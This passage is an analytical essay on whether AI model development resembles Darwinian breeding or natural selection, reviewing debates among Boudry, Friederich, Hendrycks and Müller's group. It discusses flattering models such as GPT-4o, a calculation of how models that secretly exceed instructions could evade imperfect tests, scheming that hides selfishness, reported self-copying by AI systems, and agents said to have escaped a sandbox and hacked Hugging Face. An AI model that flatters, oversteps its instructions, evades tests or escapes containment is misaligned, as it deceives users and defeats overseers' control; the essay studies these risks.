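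Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources, measured by deaths per unit of energy, even counting accidents and waste, although early critics had predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would erode safety standards. The estimated frequency of reactor core damage also fell.

These cases show that competition doesn't always make a technology more dangerous. But they aren't a fair test of what customers' preferences do alone, because regulators in both industries wrote and enforced safety standards, which resembles methodical selection. Passengers can also recognise a crash as a failure more easily than users can recognise harmful flattery, which they may enjoy.

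Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its workings are opaque. They reply that for most of history breeders worked without understanding genetics. But their own example is not very reassuring, because potato varieties often turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

Tobacco may be a closer comparison. In a later essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry writes that companies designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible. He uses this example to show that human intentions can produce a harmful product without blind evolution. The example also shows that a company can harm its customers by giving them what they keep buying.

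### Human choice without foresight

Unconscious selection is an obvious test for Boudry and Friederich's argument, since humans choose but have no plan for the line. In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary for general readers, Boudry (2025) wrongly attributes it to nature, contrasting breeders' methodical selection with "nature's unconscious selection". But in the passage from the *Origin* that he quotes next, Darwin attributes both "methodical and unconscious means of selection" to man, and then asks what nature might achieve.

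The original paper doesn't make this mistake. Boudry and Friederich describe unconscious selection as an intermediate case in which people favour certain animals or plants without forethought. They then call nature's work "unconscious", in quotation marks, which may explain the summary's wording. After that, they rarely use the intermediate case and mostly contrast domestication with blind selection.

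This omission matters because the reassurance rests on two separate claims. The first is that people decide which models have successors, so a model can't gain descendants just by copying itself or resisting its owners. This can be true even if nobody has a plan, as with Darwin's pointer owner.

The other claim is that people will select against selfishness and deceit. To do so, they have to notice these traits and prefer models without them, and users who keep whichever model they enjoy most may do neither. If people choose without foresight, then, the argument against blind selection still holds, but there is less reason to expect domestication to produce well-behaved models.

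The return of GPT-4o after users protested illustrates both points. Hendrycks had predicted that AIs would be harder to remove if people relied on them for their wellbeing, and GPT-4o could benefit from its users' attachment without wanting to survive. But people made the decisions throughout, and OpenAI retired the model again six months later.

### Faults that breeders miss

Someone who agrees with Hendrycks can accept that people breed AI models and still expect selfish traits to spread, because breeders can reject only the faults they find. *AI and Evolution*, a short version of his argument, compares AIs to businesses. A company that can deceive regulators without getting caught has an advantage over one that refuses on principle to deceive them.

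A simple calculation shows how large the advantage would have to be. Suppose some of a laboratory's candidates secretly exceed their instructions. Its tests catch a fraction d of them and never reject an innocent candidate. Among the candidates that pass, one that oversteps is k times as likely to become the basis of the next model, perhaps because it finishes more tasks. On average, overstepping becomes more common only if

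k(1 − d) > 1

If the tests catch 90 per cent of the candidates that overstep, overstepping will become more common only if it makes the ones that pass more than ten times as likely to be chosen. If the tests catch half, it has to make them more than twice as likely. Imperfect tests can therefore reduce a fault even when the fault has advantages.

But d may fall over time, because the overstepping candidates that pass will tend to be those whose behaviour is hardest to detect. If their successors inherit this trait too, the same tests will catch fewer of them in the next round. This is the best answer to Boudry and Friederich, because people could keep full control of reproduction and still make the line of models harder to supervise.

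Boudry and Friederich's best response is that this would have to continue for many generations without developers noticing and changing their tests. Developers sometimes respond to such faults, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. That supports domestication, though only for a fault that the tests caught. Neither side estimates d or k.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that a model which deliberately hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so natural selection can't have made it selfish. This objection is fair against some stories about scheming AIs, but it doesn't apply to the calculation, because a candidate could pass without deliberately hiding anything if its fault appears only in situations that the tests leave out.

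### The exchange in 2026

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels reopened the dispute. Their paper *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. They think current research is moving toward ecosystem scenarios.

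They objected that Boudry and Friederich had assumed centralised control. When a developer publishes a model's weights, users, hobbyists and competitors can copy the model and choose between versions. One company may select for docility, and a platform that adopts its model may then select for engagement. They wrote that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", in a passage that Boudry quotes.

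Boudry answers that breeding doesn't become natural selection when many people do the selecting, and he is right. Medieval crops and dog breeds came from countless decisions by thousands of people, and he notes that these decisions were often unconscious. Here he attributes unconscious selection to people, as Darwin did.

He is less convincing when he says that having a variety of selectors makes AIs less likely to all become alike, because that depends on how much the selectors' tastes differ. Darwin thought that many animal owners with nearly the same standard could slowly change a whole stock. If users of rival models all like being agreed with, their choices could push every company's models in the same direction.

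The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. Müller and his co-authors think it brings AI closer to an ecosystem. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. In Tierra, by contrast, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, with no goal set from outside. Parasites evolved there without anyone selecting for them. By Darwin's definitions, the Darwin Gödel Machine uses methodical selection for coding ability, while Tierra uses natural selection.

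Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that breeding can go wrong even under human control. People will have to judge complex AIs by their behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. The paper also cites reports of AI systems copying themselves without explicit prompting and exploiting weaknesses in other computers to do so. Müller and colleagues think these abilities could make uncontrolled evolution possible, though they don't claim that evolution produced them.

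In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that people will probably have to select AIs by their outward behaviour, but says that breeders did the same for thousands of years. He also argues that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving people, because its propagation doesn't depend on deceiving them. That isn't true where users' ratings help train the next model, since a false answer can still please people.

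A reader commenting on Boudry's essay cites the AI agents, running on OpenAI models, that escaped from a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. People had clearly lost control of what those agents were doing. But natural selection would also require the agents to make copies that differed from one another, passed on their differences, and survived at different rates because of them. The reader gives no evidence that this happened.

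The point at which breeding turns into something else may be hard to recognise. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings useful, but say regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it. Formal models can also leave the breeder out. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) represents an AI's tendency to act for itself as a heritable probability, but acknowledges that the organisations that develop and deploy AI may in reality do some of the selecting.

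### Does the analogy add anything?

The market may explain model succession without any comparison to breeding. Customers buy assistants they enjoy, and companies supply them. A company that trains its models on thumbs-up ratings will get answers that earn thumbs-ups, whether or not those answers help anyone. This seems to explain much of GPT-4o's flattery.

Boudry and Friederich raise a related objection to talk of selfish genes in domestic animals. People find a cocker spaniel's floppy ears cute, which is enough to explain the breed without saying that the dog's genes use the ears to manipulate people into copying them. Likewise, it adds nothing to say that a flattering model manipulated its way into the next generation. The objection doesn't rule out unconscious selection, which is a claim about what people chose and what later models inherited.

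The Price equation can't show that the analogy is useful either. It holds for any change in an average, so no result could contradict it. The analogy is more than a new vocabulary only if it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong.

The usual account of a mismeasured target explains why a model learns whatever raises its score. The breeders' formula also predicts how much an unrewarded trait will change when it tends to occur in the winning candidates. A critic could fairly say that this is ordinary statistics and doesn't require Darwin. The analogy is useful because it suggests measuring traits that nobody is trying to change.

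The breeding account also predicts that if users lose their taste for flattery, the trait will persist in model lines that inherited it until new training or selection removes it, while a line built from scratch may lack it. An explanation based only on today's customers and targets wouldn't predict this, because current demand would no longer support the trait. The idea isn't unique to biology, since economists also study how past choices constrain later ones.

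The breeding analogy differs most from a simple market account when two companies start with the same weights and the same written target. Darwin's explanation of Buckley's and Burgess's sheep suggests that the companies' models will grow apart in traits the target omits, following the tastes of whoever chooses between candidates. Competition for the same customers should instead make the models more alike. The family trees of models on Hugging Face fit an explanation based on common pressures better, though they provide little evidence about the models' manner.

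A laboratory could test whether choosing one candidate model over another has a lasting effect on later models by keeping a candidate it would normally discard. Suppose the chosen candidate flatters people more than the rejected one. The laboratory gives both the same further training and compares their successors. If the successors flatter equally across many such pairs, the choice had no lasting effect, and current training and demand would be enough to explain the flattery.

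In Tice and colleagues' experiment with text about AI, identical post-training preserved one inherited difference and reversed another, which suggests that the answer will vary by trait. The breeding account would fail for any trait that the next round of training always erased.

If market competition overrides what people want, as in Hendrycks's account, traits that help a model spread should increase even when developers and customers can see them and dislike them. If people are breeding the models, such traits should become rarer. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra and the lack of a clear rise in sycophancy since 2024 both fit breeding better. Hidden faults can't help distinguish the two accounts, because both predict that an unnoticed fault will spread if it helps a model get chosen.
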